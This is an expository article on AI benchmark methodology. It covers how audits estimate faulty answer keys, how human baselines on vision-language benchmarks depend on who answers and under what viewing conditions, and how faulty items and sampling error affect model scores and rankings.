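Suppose an audit flags a share *f* of the items, a share *π* of the flagged items is faulty, and a share *m* of the unflagged ones is faulty too. The benchmark's error rate is

$$e=f\pi+(1-f)\,m$$

Checking only the flagged items measures *π* but not *m*. A strict flagging rule can have a high *π* and still miss most faults.

*BEAR-Bench* (Chubarova, Kuleshova and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 questions about business and scientific documents in English and Russian. Before release, its builders had eight strong models answer every question. They flagged an item if at least three models gave the identical answer and a scoring model had marked all eight answers wrong. Human checkers found 99% of the flagged items faulty or ambiguous, and the builders removed all the flagged items. When they had a random sample of the remaining items checked,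 only 84.4% of the answer keys passed.

About one in six answer keys was still doubtful after the builders had removed nearly everything their flag could find. The flag was almost never wrong, but it missed many doubtful keys because it triggers only when three models word a free answer identically, and a single model that matches a bad key prevents it. Without the random sample, a reader who saw only the 99% figure might have concluded that the benchmark was almost clean.

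The share of flagged items that turn out to be faulty mostly reflects how strict the flag is:

| Audit | What triggers a flag | Who decides | Flagged items judged faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, MMGist | any of five rules | five models, then experts | 29% |
| DatologyAI team, MMMU-Pro | all 27 models fail | GPT-5.2 | 49% |
| DatologyAI team, driving | all 27 models fail | GPT-5.2 | 86% |
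| Chubarova and colleagues, BEAR-Bench | three identical answers, all eight wrong | people | 99% |

Neither these percentages nor the share of items an audit deletes is a benchmark's error rate. If the experts were right about MMGist's 1,569 faults, at least 18% of the items that had passed its first two filters were faulty. Flagging does not measure *m*, the number of faults left among the 7,262 remaining items.

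Flags are still useful for choosing which items to read first. A good design combines them with a random sample of the rest. In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 items, an audit flags 100. People read all 100 and find 60 faulty, then read a random 200 of the other 900 and find 10 faulty, or 5%. The estimate for the whole benchmark is 60 + 0.05 × 900 = 105 faulty items, or 10.5%, with a margin of sampling error of about 2.7 points. Counting only the faults found among flagged items would have given 6%. Reading 300 items drawn at random from the whole benchmark would take the same effort and give a margin of about 3.5 points, so the flags improve the estimate, provided that people also read unflagged items.

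The people who read the sample should not know which items the models flagged, or they will look harder for faults in those. As with any key, they should answer each item before they see the key, and a second person should repeat the work. A model can't replace them, because if it shares the errors of the models that produced the flags, it will tend to approve the wrong keys that the flags missed, and the estimate of *m* will be too low.

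If people want to use parts of a benchmark separately, each part also needs its own sample. In DatBench, the share of items deleted ranged from 0% to 49.8% across datasets, so an average could be far off for any one dataset. Even if people check 100 random items and find no faults, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

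## Human accuracy as a reference point

Besides having people judge the items in audits, benchmark builders have people take the test and report their accuracy next to the models' scores. This human score depends on who answered, how many items they saw, how much time they had, whether they could look things up, and what they were paid. It also depends on how the builders combined several people's answers, which can change the score by ten points even when the answers are the same.

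### Three students per subject in MMMU

For MMMU, Yue and colleagues recruited 90 college seniors, three for each of the 30 subjects. Each student answered the 30 validation questions in their own subject. They could consult their textbooks but not search the internet, and had to write out how they solved each problem. The paper calls them experts and reports three scores: 76.2% for the "worst", 82.6% for the "medium" and 88.6% for the "best". MMMU-Pro renames these low, medium and high.

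Each of these scores combines several students' results, because no student answered more than 30 of the 900 questions. The researchers most likely ranked the three students in each subject, then pooled the results of the 30 top students, the 30 middle students and the 30 lowest students separately.

If so, luck alone could produce most of the spread. Suppose all three students in a subject were equally good, with an 82.5% chance of answering any question correctly. Over 30 questions, a student's score would then vary by chance with a standard deviation of

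$$\sqrt{\frac{0.825\times 0.175}{30}}\approx 6.9\ \text{points}$$

If three scores differ only by luck, the best is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and the worst is equally far below it. The expected scores are then 76.6%, 82.5% and 88.4%, almost exactly the published ones. Luck would produce a smaller spread if the questions varied in difficulty, so some of the published spread probably reflects real differences between the students. Still, 88.6% is a poor estimate of what the strongest students can do, and the average of the three scores, about 82.5%, is a better summary of the group.

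In another respect the comparison favours people, because each student answered questions only in their own subject, while a model has to answer questions on pharmacy, music and accounting alike. A single student would score far below 82.6% on all 900 questions. The scores are also a poor guide to how professionals would perform, since the test-takers were college seniors with textbooks. Yue and colleagues warn that performance on MMMU does not map directly onto the "90th percentile of skilled adults", a threshold used in one definition of expert-level AI.

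### How MMMU-Pro got its human scores

MMMU-Pro lists human scores of 73.0%, 80.8% and 85.4%. Nobody took the test to produce them. Yue and colleagues judged a new human evaluation too slow and expensive, and estimated the scores from the MMMU students' answers. They give three reasons why this should work:

- The content and difficulty of the questions had not changed.
- The students had written out their solutions, so few of their answers were guesses.
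- People combine text and pictures easily, so they should do as well when the whole question is inside a picture.

The estimate uses the 577 MMMU-Pro questions that come from MMMU's validation set. The medium group had written solutions for 532 of them and got 462 of those right. The researchers kept these answers as they were. They treated the other 45 as guesses. With four options the students had got 12 of the 45 right, and the estimate credits them with four now that there are ten options. The total is 466 out of 577, or 80.8%. (The published formula multiplies the 45 questions by their own share of the 577, not by the one-in-ten chance of a lucky guess. For this group the difference is at most one question.)

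The estimate therefore assumes that a student who wrote out a solution would have given the same answer if the question had included six more options. This is reasonable for a calculation that ends in a number, but less safe for a question that asks which explanation fits best, because the student may have reached the answer by ruling out the other three.

When the number of options rose from four to ten, GPT-4o's measured score fell by 10.7 points, while the medium group's estimated score fell by 1.3. The gap between them grew from 17.4 points to 26.8, but the human part of that change is an estimate. If some of the new options are tempting, or even defensible, they would have lowered people's scores too. Yue and colleagues list the reliance on estimated human performance among the paper's limitations.

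### Different people, different scores

Other builders have tested quite different groups:

| Benchmark | Who answered | Conditions | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 90 college seniors, each in their own subject | Textbooks but no web search | 76.2%, 82.6%, 88.6% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk with at least a high school diploma | 20 minutes for five questions, after two easy qualifying questions in the same session | 60.3% |
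| CharXiv (charts from scientific papers) | In-house participants | The same questions and instructions as the models | 80.5% on reasoning questions, 92.1% on descriptive ones |
| FriendBench (short videos) | About 90 paid online raters per format | One forced choice per clip | 60.9% for the average rater |

A model that scores 65% on MathVista is above the human score, while a model that scores 75% on MMMU is below all three of that benchmark's human scores. This doesn't show that the first model is better or that mathematics is easier for machines, because the benchmarks tested different groups of people. MathVista's human score comes from online workers who had a few minutes per question, and a group of mathematics students would presumably score much higher. CharXiv's participants were closer to the project, and people who read charts for a living may find its questions easier than the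 general public would.

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most fully described of the four. Its task is to judge whether two people in a 20-second clip already know each other or have just met. All the pairs play the same ice-breaker game, discussing a question such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic doesn't give the answer away. There are 96 pairs, half of them strangers.

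The researchers recruited raters on Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. The raters were US nationals living in the US, with equal numbers of men and women, and had reported no hearing difficulties or autism diagnosis. Separate panels read a transcript, listened to the audio, or watched the video with sound. Each rater judged 32 of the 96 pairs, and 25 to 35 people judged each pair. The researchers adapted the models' prompt from the raters' instructions. They also released the ratings, so others can compute the human score differently.

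### The average person or the majority

When several people answer each item, a builder can average their individual accuracies or take a majority vote and score that. The two numbers can be far apart. If three people are each right with probability *p* on a yes/no item, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

For *p* = 0.8 this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so three people who would each score 80% score 89.6% as a panel. This gain of 9.6 points is close to the largest that a vote of three can bring on yes/no items. The gain shrinks as *p* approaches 1, disappears at 0.5, and becomes a loss below that.

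Girard and colleagues report both numbers, in per cent:

| | Average rater | Majority of raters | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.9 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Audio | 56.3 | 63.5 | 66.7 |
| Video with sound | 60.9 | 71.9 | 66.7 |

On video, the best model scores about six points above the average rater but about five below the raters' majority vote, so whether it outperforms humans depends on the baseline. The second gap is only five of the 96 clips, and the researchers found no statistically reliable difference between the best model and the majority vote in any format.

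The table also shows the limits of majority voting. On transcripts, raters did no better than chance, and combining about 30 of them barely helped because there was almost no information to combine. On video, if 31 raters each had an independent 60.9% chance of being right on every clip, their majority vote would be right about 89% of the time. The actual figure was 71.9%, so the raters must have shared many errors, presumably because some pairs of strangers get on so well that most viewers take them for friends.

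*WOVEN* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports human accuracy as the average across annotators. The benchmark asks how actions change a scene, for example which of four pictures shows a room after the camera has turned. Three annotators who were not authors, paid at local wage standards, answered 990 items through an interface that saved each answer immediately and allowed no changes. Their mean accuracy was 92.3%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote over the same answers would have been about 98% accurate.

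Annotators' errors on WOVEN probably weren't independent. In a separate check of its items, two annotators answered 250 questions without seeing the keys and got 15 and 16 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be expected to miss the same question about once. They both missed six questions, and on five of those they chose the same wrong option. A majority vote would therefore have helped less than predicted by the formula, which assumes independent errors.

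In *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), models follow a story told in images and say what motivates a character, using categories from two psychological theories, Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Reiss's 16 basic desires. An answer can contain several categories and counts only if the whole set is right. The human baseline is the majority vote of three graduate students who took the same test and had not helped to write the keys. They scored between 60.7% and 78.6% on the four question types, and the best model on each type scored 22 to 33 percentage points lower.

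Each model answered alone, so part of that gap is the advantage of a panel over an individual. The gap is probably too wide for voting to explain all of it. But when people and models are only a few points apart, the choice between mean individual accuracy and majority-vote accuracy could determine which group scores higher, so benchmark builders should report both, or at least release the individual answers.

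### Two meanings of a ceiling

Papers often call a human score a ceiling, which can mean two things. The first is the best possible accuracy, the score of a test taker who reads every image correctly and knows everything the questions require. This is below 100% only if some items have wrong answer keys or ask questions the image doesn't settle. The second is the level of agreement among people. It matters when the answer key is itself a human judgment, because disagreement among people then limits how reliably anyone can match the key.

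On five of the 250 questions in WOVEN's check, or 2%, both annotators chose the same answer, which differed from the key. Fan and colleagues take this as an upper limit on the share of wrong keys, though the true share could be higher because both annotators can make the same mistake as the key. If the 2% estimate is roughly right, a perfect test taker would score about 98%, nearly six points above the human mean. The remaining human errors were slips, which a model need not repeat.

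FriendBench's answer key is also factual, since two people either had met or had not. A model could in principle be more accurate than the crowd by using cues that viewers miss. Even the best possible model may score well below 100%, though, because an unknown number of clips may contain no cue at all.

MultivationBench is closer to the second idea. Three annotators made the answer keys by judging what a fictional character wants, with good but incomplete agreement (Fleiss' kappa between 0.75 and 0.81). So when the human panel scores 63.9% on one question type, the answers marked wrong include both mistakes and defensible readings that differ from the key. VQA's human accuracy was similar, since it measured how well one worker's answers matched those of nine others.

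A model can look superhuman when its agreement with the average human rating is compared with the agreement between two individual raters. *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from 1 to 10 for figures in computer science papers, covering qualities such as legibility and consistency with the caption. Each of the 1,200 test figures received at least three ratings from a pool of 16 trained annotators. A model came within one point of the average human rating in 93.4% of cases, while two human raters came within one point of each other in only 71.5%. The paper calls the 71.5% the rater ceiling, so the model appears to be about 22 percentage points above it.

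The two percentages measure different things. An average of several ratings cancels much of the raters' individual noise, so it is an easier target than another person's single rating. A simple model shows how much easier. Assume that raters scatter around a shared opinion in a bell curve, with no one consistently strict or lenient. If pairs of raters are within a point of each other 71.5% of the time, each rater's standard deviation is about 0.66 points. Then:

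| Comparison | Within one point |
|---|---|
| One person with one other person | 71.5% |
| One person with the average of three others | 81% |
| The exact shared opinion with the average of three people | 99% |

Nearly ten points of the apparent advantage thus come from the change of target. The rest could mean that the model predicts the consensus better than one person does, which is a limited ability. Overall ratings in this benchmark cluster near 8.05 because most published figures are good, so a program that always answered 8 would have no noise either and would often land within a point of the average. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the average and agreement among raters measure different things.

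A like-for-like test would compare each person with the average of the other raters, and compare the model with those same averages. VQA used a similar leave-one-out step in 2015.

### What builders should report

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes comparing models with a representative sample of educated adults tested under the same conditions. This baseline suits claims about people in general, but it suits specialist benchmarks less well. Such a sample would do badly on MMMU's pharmacy questions, so beating it would be little evidence of how a model compares with pharmacists. Benchmark builders should therefore use the group that their claim is about as the baseline, and name it.

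Two publications from 2025 cover what readers need to know about a human baseline. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in AI evaluations and published a checklist for designing and reporting them. STREAM is a standard for reporting chemical and biological safety tests of AI models, but its guidance on human baselines isn't specific to those fields. Under the standard, developers who compare a model with people should describe the sample, give the full scores with their uncertainty, and state what resources and incentives the people had.

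Builders of visual benchmarks most need to add an estimate of uncertainty to their human baselines. WOVEN's human accuracy of 92.3% comes from nearly 3,000 answers, so the choice of items adds little error. But only three people gave those answers, and a different three could have scored several points higher or lower. Publishing each person's score, unlike adding more items, would give readers some idea of that range.

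### Models that have passed the human scores

By the end of 2025, laboratories had reported scores above several of these human figures:

| Benchmark | Human score | Model score, from its developer |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 60.3% | GPT-4o, 63.8% (OpenAI, May 2024) |
| MMMU | 76.2%, 82.6%, 88.6% | GPT-5, 84.2% (OpenAI, August 2025) |
| CharXiv, reasoning questions | 80.5% | GPT-5, 81.1% (OpenAI, August 2025) |
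| MMMU-Pro | 73.0%, 80.8%, 85.4% (estimated) | Gemini 3 Pro, 81.0% (Google, November 2025) |

The laboratories have released much stronger models since, so the upper figures for MMMU and MMMU-Pro may have fallen too.

These results show that a single model can match students across 30 subjects, with the students working in their own fields and allowed their textbooks, which no person could do. But the margins over the middle groups are small. GPT-5 leads by 1.6 points on MMMU, or about 14 questions in 900, which is less than the sampling error of about 2.4 points. On MMMU-Pro it leads by 0.2 points over a human score that nobody measured. Part of an MMMU score also comes from knowledge that needs no picture, so outscoring the students doesn't show that a model sees as well as they do.

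People and models can be equally accurate overall but answer very differently. On FriendBench's videos, the best model recognised 91.7% of the strangers but only 41.7% of the friends, because it tended to answer "strangers". The average rater recognised 63.2% of the strangers and 58.7% of the friends. If two thirds or more of the pairs in the test had been friends, the model would have scored below the average rater.

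On other benchmarks, models were still far behind people in 2026. The best of the 38 models that Fan and colleagues tested on WOVEN, GPT-5.4, scored 65.8%, while the annotators scored 92.3%. They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on WOVEN's own training items, and its score rose from 26.4% to 89.3%, three points below the annotators. In a second test, they kept the action and the question but changed an object's position, orientation or appearance in the starting picture. People scored 98.0% on it and the trained model 38.3%.

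## How viewing conditions change human accuracy

The same people can score very differently on the same items depending on how long they see each picture and whether they know the question beforehand. A brief look gives them the general sense of a scene, and knowing the question lets them search it for what they need. HumanVQA, which Kang and colleagues finished in November 2026, measures how much these conditions affect the human scores that benchmark builders report alongside model scores.

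### An audit of 101 benchmark papers

VLMEvalKit is a toolkit that runs vision-language models on published benchmarks. Kang and colleagues first reviewed the 101 papers that introduce its benchmarks, as of January 2026, and noted whether the builders had tested people and how.

Fifty-two papers have no human baseline. Another 28 give a human score but not the number of people who produced it, so at most 21 give both. By one count, only *MMLongBench-Doc* (2024), the benchmark of long PDF documents, states a time limit. Only the paper on V\*, a benchmark about small objects in large photographs, gives the screen resolution.

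The claim about time limits is wrong, or at least depends on a narrow definition. The previous section's 20-minute limit for online workers comes from the appendix of *MathVista* (2023), which EvalScope's documentation page *VLMEvalKit Backend* lists among the toolkit's benchmarks. *MVI-Bench* (2025) allowed five seconds per question, though its builders may not have been among the 101. The claim about screens looks doubtful too. *V\** (Wu and Xie, 2023) gives the average resolution of its photographs (2246 × 1582 pixels), but its account of the benchmark and its results doesn't mention a screen.

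The audit's method may explain the omission. GPT-4o located the relevant sections of each paper, and a researcher then checked every entry. This check corrects passages that the model misread, but it can easily miss a passage that the model never found. The relevant passage in MathVista is more than 30 pages in. The main result still holds, because a few more papers with time limits would be a small share of the 49 with a human baseline.

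### Four ways to see the same picture

Kang and colleagues drew 96 items at random from each of ten benchmark subsets, 960 in all. Some items involve choosing which of two similar captions fits a picture, and others involve small details in high-resolution photographs. The researchers cut every item to two options, the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, so that guessing would score 50% on every subset.

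A trial in which the participant knew the question beforehand went like this:

1. The participant read the question and pressed the space bar.
2. The picture appeared, either for 80 milliseconds or until the participant pressed the space bar again.
3. A patch of visual noise replaced it for 100 or 200 milliseconds.
4. The question came back, and the participant chose an answer.

In the other trials, participants saw the question only at step 4. Eighty milliseconds is generally too short to move the eyes, so people shown the picture for that long got a single glance. In all four conditions, the picture had disappeared by the time they answered, even when they had been free to study it.

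The 100 main participants worked online and answered 240 items each, giving every item between four and nine answers per condition. They matched a rectangle on the screen to a credit card, which let the software fix the pictures' physical width at 2.5, 4.2 or 6.7 inches, and the instructions told them to sit 22 inches away. Another 20 people did the experiment in a laboratory, and 33 more answered some of the items with their original options. That makes 153 people and 35,136 trials, though the accuracies below come only from the 100:

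| Condition | Question first shown | Picture shown for | Human accuracy (%) | Models above people, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | After the picture | 80 ms | 66.9 | 13 |
| Cued glimpse | Before the picture | 80 ms | 68.7 | 13 |
| Free viewing | After the picture | As long as the person wanted | 75.8 | 7 |
| Guided search | Before the picture | As long as the person wanted | 81.0 | 6 |

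Having more time to look improved accuracy more than seeing the question first. More time added 8.8 points when people saw the question only after looking. Seeing the question first added 5.2 points when people had time to look, but only 1.8 when they got a glance, because they had no chance to use it.

Overall, human accuracy varied by 14 points across viewing conditions, but the range differed a lot between benchmarks. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, accuracy was 24.4 points higher with guided search than with a glimpse. On SugarCrepe, which asks people to choose between two captions, it was 6.7 points higher.

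The 14-point gain also understates the change, because guesses are right half the time. With the correction for guessing used earlier for MMMU-Pro, people knew the answer to about 34% of items after a glimpse and 62% under guided search.

### The same model above and below people

Whether a model "beats humans" on these items can depend on the viewing condition. Seven models, scoring between 68.9% and 75.9%, were more accurate than people in the glimpse condition but less accurate than people in guided search, so a builder could truthfully call any of them better or worse than humans. The other 13 models scored either above people in every condition or below them in every condition. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 93.5%, was far above even guided search, while the weakest seven were below the glimpse condition.

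The count of seven therefore depends on which models the researchers chose. Most of the models were small or several years old, and six were dual encoders such as CLIP, which turn the picture and each answer into separate vectors and pick the closest match. If the comparison included only the strongest models of late 2026, the viewing condition would probably change few verdicts on these items. The viewing condition matters when a model's score is close to the human score, which is also when people are most likely to dispute the comparison.

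### Restoring the original options

Cutting every item to two options makes benchmarks comparable, but it also makes the items easier and removes distracters that the builders had chosen with care. Kang and colleagues therefore gave 192 items from four of the benchmarks to the 33 additional participants with all their original options, four on average. Human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. The last two columns below apply the correction for guessing, with chance at 25% for the original options:

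| Condition | Accuracy, two options (%) | Accuracy, original options (%) | Known answers, two options (%) | Known answers, original options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 59.2 | 41.1 | 18 | 21 |
| Cued glimpse | 62.3 | 41.5 | 25 | 22 |
| Free viewing | 67.2 | 51.0 | 34 | 35 |
| Guided search | 73.6 | 57.8 | 47 | 44 |

Nearly all of the drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. Accuracy was still higher with guided search than with the glimpse, by 14.4 points in the two-option format and 16.7 points with the original options.

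Models lost somewhat more accuracy than guessing explains when given the original answer options instead of two. The 14 models that answer in text averaged 74.9% with two options and 56.5% with the original ones, or about 50% and 42% after correcting for guessing. One small model, Qwen2.5-3B, fell from 81.7% to 51.3%, which took it from above the guided-search score to below it. On these 192 items, 13 models beat the glimpse score and eight beat the guided-search score with two options, compared with 11 and six with the original options. The answer format can therefore also change whether a model beats people, so people and models should get the same format.

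### Published scores and the V\* gap

Three of the ten benchmarks came with a single published human score:

| Benchmark | Published (%) | Glimpse | Cued glimpse | Free viewing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground (matching captions to pictures) | 89.5 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 81.7 | 87.5 |
| MMVP (pairs of similar pictures) | 95.7 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 75.2 | 82.5 |
| V\* (small objects in large photographs) | 98.95 | 48.0 | 47.8 | 51.7 | 60.6 |

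Winoground's published human score is within two points of the guided-search score. MMVP's is 13 points higher than the guided-search score, and the real difference is larger because MMVP gave credit only when a person answered both questions in a pair correctly. If errors were independent, someone who answered 82.5% of single questions correctly would get both right in 68% of pairs.

On V\*, people scored at chance (50%) after a glimpse and 60.6% under guided search, which is 38 points below the published figure. The two-option format can't explain the gap, since it raises the score from random guessing from 36% on the original benchmark to 50% here. The sampling of items can't explain it either, because if the published score is right, people missed only about two of V\*'s 191 questions, and no random choice of 96 could lower their score to 60.6%.

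The size of the pictures on the screen is a much better explanation. The laboratory monitor has about 90 pixels per inch, so a picture 6.7 inches wide takes up about 600 pixels, while the average V\* photograph is 2,246 pixels wide. An object 20 pixels across in the file shrinks to about five on the screen. Participants could not zoom in, although Wu and Xie introduce their search method by comparing it to people zooming in on their phones.

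Across all ten benchmarks, going from the smallest pictures to the largest raised accuracy by only 2.7 points. Small objects could still explain the errors, because the objects may be too small to make out even at 6.7 inches. Kang and colleagues say that a condition with zoom would test this explanation directly, but they have not run one.

Short viewing times may also have contributed. People who could study the picture for as long as they liked (in practice up to 50 seconds) typically moved on after two or three seconds. That is long enough to see what a street scene contains but perhaps not to find a small sign in it. The published V\* score may also come from people who were more patient or knew the benchmark, but the paper's description of the benchmark doesn't identify them.

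A video's frame rate can determine whether people can do a task at all. *Time Blindness* (2025) uses videos whose content is visible only through changes between frames. Three people watched 120 of them, and their accuracy was 95.6% at 30 frames per second, 59.4% at 10 and 0% at one. The four models tested scored 0% at every frame rate, so the gap between people and models narrowed as the frame rate fell and disappeared at one frame per second.

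### Which items people and models miss

Since every item has answers from people in four conditions, Kang and colleagues could also compare which items people and models get wrong. They treated an item as one that people got right if at least half of those who saw it in a given condition chose the key. A model and the human majority then disagree on an item if only one of them is right. If a model is right on a share *a* of the items and the majority on a share *h*, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on a share

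$$a(1-h)+(1-a)h$$

The researchers divided the observed disagreement by this expected value. A ratio of 1 means that the model's errors are unrelated to people's, and a lower ratio means that the model and people tend to miss the same items. SigLIP, one of the dual encoders, disagreed with the glimpse majority on about 370 items, compared with about 430 expected by chance, for a ratio of 0.87.

Five of the six dual encoders had their lowest ratio with the glimpse, and the sixth with the cued glimpse. Of the 14 models that answer in text, eight came closest to guided search, three to free viewing, and the three least accurate to the glimpse or the cued glimpse. The dual encoders' results fit how they work, because they process the picture before they have the question, like someone who glances first and hears the question later.

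The evidence for this parallel is weaker than the counts suggest. The dual encoders scored between 57% and 64%, lower than every model in the other group, and inaccurate models tend to resemble the glimpse results whatever their design. When the researchers shuffled each model's correct answers among items of similar difficulty for people, they found that the dual encoders resembled the glimpse results about as much as their accuracy predicts. Nine of the 14 other models leaned towards guided search more than they did in the shuffled data. Individual matches are also uncertain, because the number of models closest to guided search varied from four to 11 depending on how the researchers treated ties and measured agreement. Kang and colleagues draw conclusions only about the two groups and do not claim that models and people share a mechanism.

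The items that people missed are more useful for judging the human baseline. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 items that most guided-search participants got wrong. For the 11 most accurate models that answer in text, 76% of these items came from V\*, MME-RealWorld and RealWorldQA, which make up 30% of the set. All 11 solved 18 items that at most half of the guided-search participants got right, and nine of those were from V\*. Since all 11 models matched the key on these items, participants are more likely to have missed them because they couldn't read the picture than because the key was wrong.

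Few items were easy for people but hard for models. Of the 518 items that at least 85% of the guided-search participants answered correctly, only two were missed by nine or more of the 11 models.

Builders still have to test people to get several human reference points, because the cheaper method of having models imitate people did not reproduce human results. The researchers told 12 models to predict what a person would answer under each of four conditions, such as after an 80-millisecond glimpse. The instructions changed between 9% and 60% of the answers, but the models' accuracy varied by at most three points across the conditions, compared with 14 points for people. The instructions also did not bring the models' answers closer to those people had given in the same conditions.

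### The recommended protocol

Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard human reference. It is the condition closest to how researchers test models, and people's answers were most consistent in it. The average agreement between one participant and the majority of the others, corrected for chance, was 0.63, against 0.37 after a glimpse. They add three requirements:

- People and models should get the same items, options and scoring.
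- If an item depends on fine detail, people should be able to zoom in or see the picture at full resolution. Otherwise the builder should label the human score as limited by the display.
- The paper should report how long people saw the picture, whether the question came first, the picture's size and resolution, the viewing distance, the answer format, the number of people per item and how well they agreed.

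Participants in guided search still answered from memory, whereas a model has the picture and the question together while it produces its answer. Benchmark builders who adopt the protocol could keep the picture on the screen until the person answers, which would probably help most on items with several details to compare.

The researchers warn that guided search is a standard reference for human accuracy, not a ceiling. On V\*, for example, a model that scores 70% would beat people by more than nine points under this protocol, even though people scored almost 99% in the original test. The comparison would be fair for people looking at small pictures without zoom, but it would be weak evidence of who is better at finding small objects.

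*DynaPix* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own human test, which it calls a validity probe. The task is to pick which of four candidates shows the state that a simulated scene will reach later. When the question specified only how much time would pass, the best model scored 27.3%, barely above chance, which could have meant that the questions were unanswerable. A majority vote of three people scored 83.3%, so the questions are answerable. Individually, the three scored 83.3%, 100% and 83.3%, which suggests that each answered very few items of this kind, perhaps six or 12. That is too few to measure how well people do the task.

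## What the checks do to scores and rankings

People use benchmarks mainly to rank models. Faulty items that affect all models equally can shift every score without changing the ranking. If they affect some models more than others, they can reverse the ranking even when the scores barely change.

### The arithmetic of faulty items

Suppose 8% of a benchmark's items have a wrong key. A model that answers every question correctly loses all of those items and scores 92%. A weaker model loses less, because some of its mistakes happen to match the wrong keys. With four options, and mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong answers, a model with true accuracy *a* scores

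$$0.92\,a+0.08\,\frac{1-a}{3}$$

Now suppose that the keys are right, but 20% of the items are solvable from the text and every model solves them. A model that gets a share *a* of the other items right scores 0.2 + 0.8*a*. Scores in per cent:

| True accuracy | Score with 8% wrong keys | Score with 20% text-only solvable items |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.0 | 100 |
| 70 | 65.2 | 76 |
| 50 | 47.3 | 60 |
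| Gap between the last two models | 17.9 | 16 |

Both faults narrow the 20-point gap, and neither changes the order, because each puts every model's accuracy through the same increasing formula.

The order can change when a fault helps one model more than another. Say one model gets 60% of the items that need their picture and a second gets 56%. The second has a more knowledgeable language part and solves every text-only solvable item, while the first solves only 60% of them. If a fifth of the benchmark is text-only solvable, the second model scores 64.8% and the first 60.0%, so the weaker reader of pictures leads. In general, if one model leads by *g* points on the sound items and the other by *h* points on the faulty ones, the order flips once the share of faulty items exceeds

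$$x^*=\frac{g}{g+h}$$

Here that is 4/(4 + 40), or 9%. When two models have similar scores, a few faulty items can reverse their ranking if the models differ a lot on those items.

Even a benchmark with no faulty items has sampling error, because a different set of similar questions would give a slightly different score. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 2.5 points either way for a score *p* near 80% on *n* = 1,000 items. The margin for the difference between two such models is about 3.5 points if their results are independent.

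Two models' errors are rarely unrelated, because both models answer the same items and tend to miss many of the same ones. Only items that exactly one model gets right can separate their scores. If those items make up a share *d* of a benchmark's *n* items and the scores are close, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 1.96 × √(*d*/*n*). On 1,000 items, two models that score 80% with unrelated errors differ on 32% of items, which gives a margin of 3.5 points. If they differ on only 10%, the margin is 2.0 points.

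*ASTERISM* hand-checked all 400 items in a hard subset. On this subset, Claude Opus 5.5 leads Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the strongest open model, by 7.2 points (95% interval 2.0 to 12.4). More items would narrow the interval but would not remove the error caused by faulty items. A flawless model would still score 92% on a million items if 8% of the answer keys were wrong.

### Lower scores, nearly the same order

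Yuan and colleagues compared 27 models on the original 23,250 items and on the 7,262 that passed their three filters. The average score fell by about a third, from 62.0% to 41.7%. They attribute the drop to text shortcuts and saturated items that had inflated the original scores.

But removing easy items lowers scores even when nothing is wrong with them. The saturation filter alone removed 21% of the pool. If the models get 95% of those items right, removing them lowers an average score of 62% to about 53%. Nearly half of the drop would then come only from excluding easy questions. Removing wrong answer keys, by contrast, raises the scores of good models.

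The order of the models barely changed. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.98. The top four models kept their places, and 21 of the 27 moved by at most one. The largest falls were GPT-5's, from 5th to 8th, and Claude Haiku 4.5's, from 18th to 22nd. By a count from the published scores, 15 of the 351 pairs of models swapped order, and in 12 of those the two models had been less than 2.5 points apart.

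Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 28.0 points, while the top model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost 12.1. One possible reason is that Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the five models whose answers without images decided which items to drop, so the filter removed many items it could solve that way. This can't be the only reason, because two of the other four, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini, moved up.

Yuan and colleagues also report that the smaller set separates models 78% better, as measured by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their average. The standard deviation rose by only about 20%, from 9.6 to 11.5 points, and the rest of the increase comes from a lower average score. The gap between the five best and the five worst models also grew by 20%, from 26.9 to 32.3 points.

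With fewer than a third of the items left, sampling error grows by a factor of about 1.8. The filtered set separates models better than a random set of the same size would, and it costs much less to run than the full pool, but the full pool still has less sampling error relative to the gaps it measures between models. For a laboratory that runs the benchmark every week, the lower cost may well matter more.

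### Why a high rank correlation proves little

A correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it sounds that the filters preserved what mattered. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, the paper on DatBench, calls rank correlation a "low-bar" metric. The DatologyAI team found that even small random subsets of the items reproduced the order of the 27 models. The models differ so much in size that almost any set of questions separates the largest from the smallest.

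If two models with true accuracies of 70% and 50% answer the same 100 random items, the better one scores higher more than 99 times in 100. If the true accuracies are 70% and 68%, it scores higher only about 62 times in 100. Models whose accuracies span 40 points form many pairs of the first kind and few of the second, so the correlation stays high even if the close pairs are ordered at random. Yuan and colleagues' 27 models ranged from 39.7% to 77.3% on the original pool, and a random sample of 7,262 items would probably have reproduced their order about as well.

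This is why the DatologyAI team selected items by their point-biserial correlation instead. On its "general" benchmarks, which include VQA v2 and MMMU-Pro, models scored between 65% and 80% on the original items and between 10% and 65% on the selected ones. Part of that wider spread is automatic, because the team plotted the same 27 models it had used to find the items on which models differed most. The team expects the most informative items to change for larger models.

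Some scores in the counting category rose, which the team attributes to removing wrong answer keys that had penalised correct answers. Making a benchmark more accurate therefore does not always make it harder.

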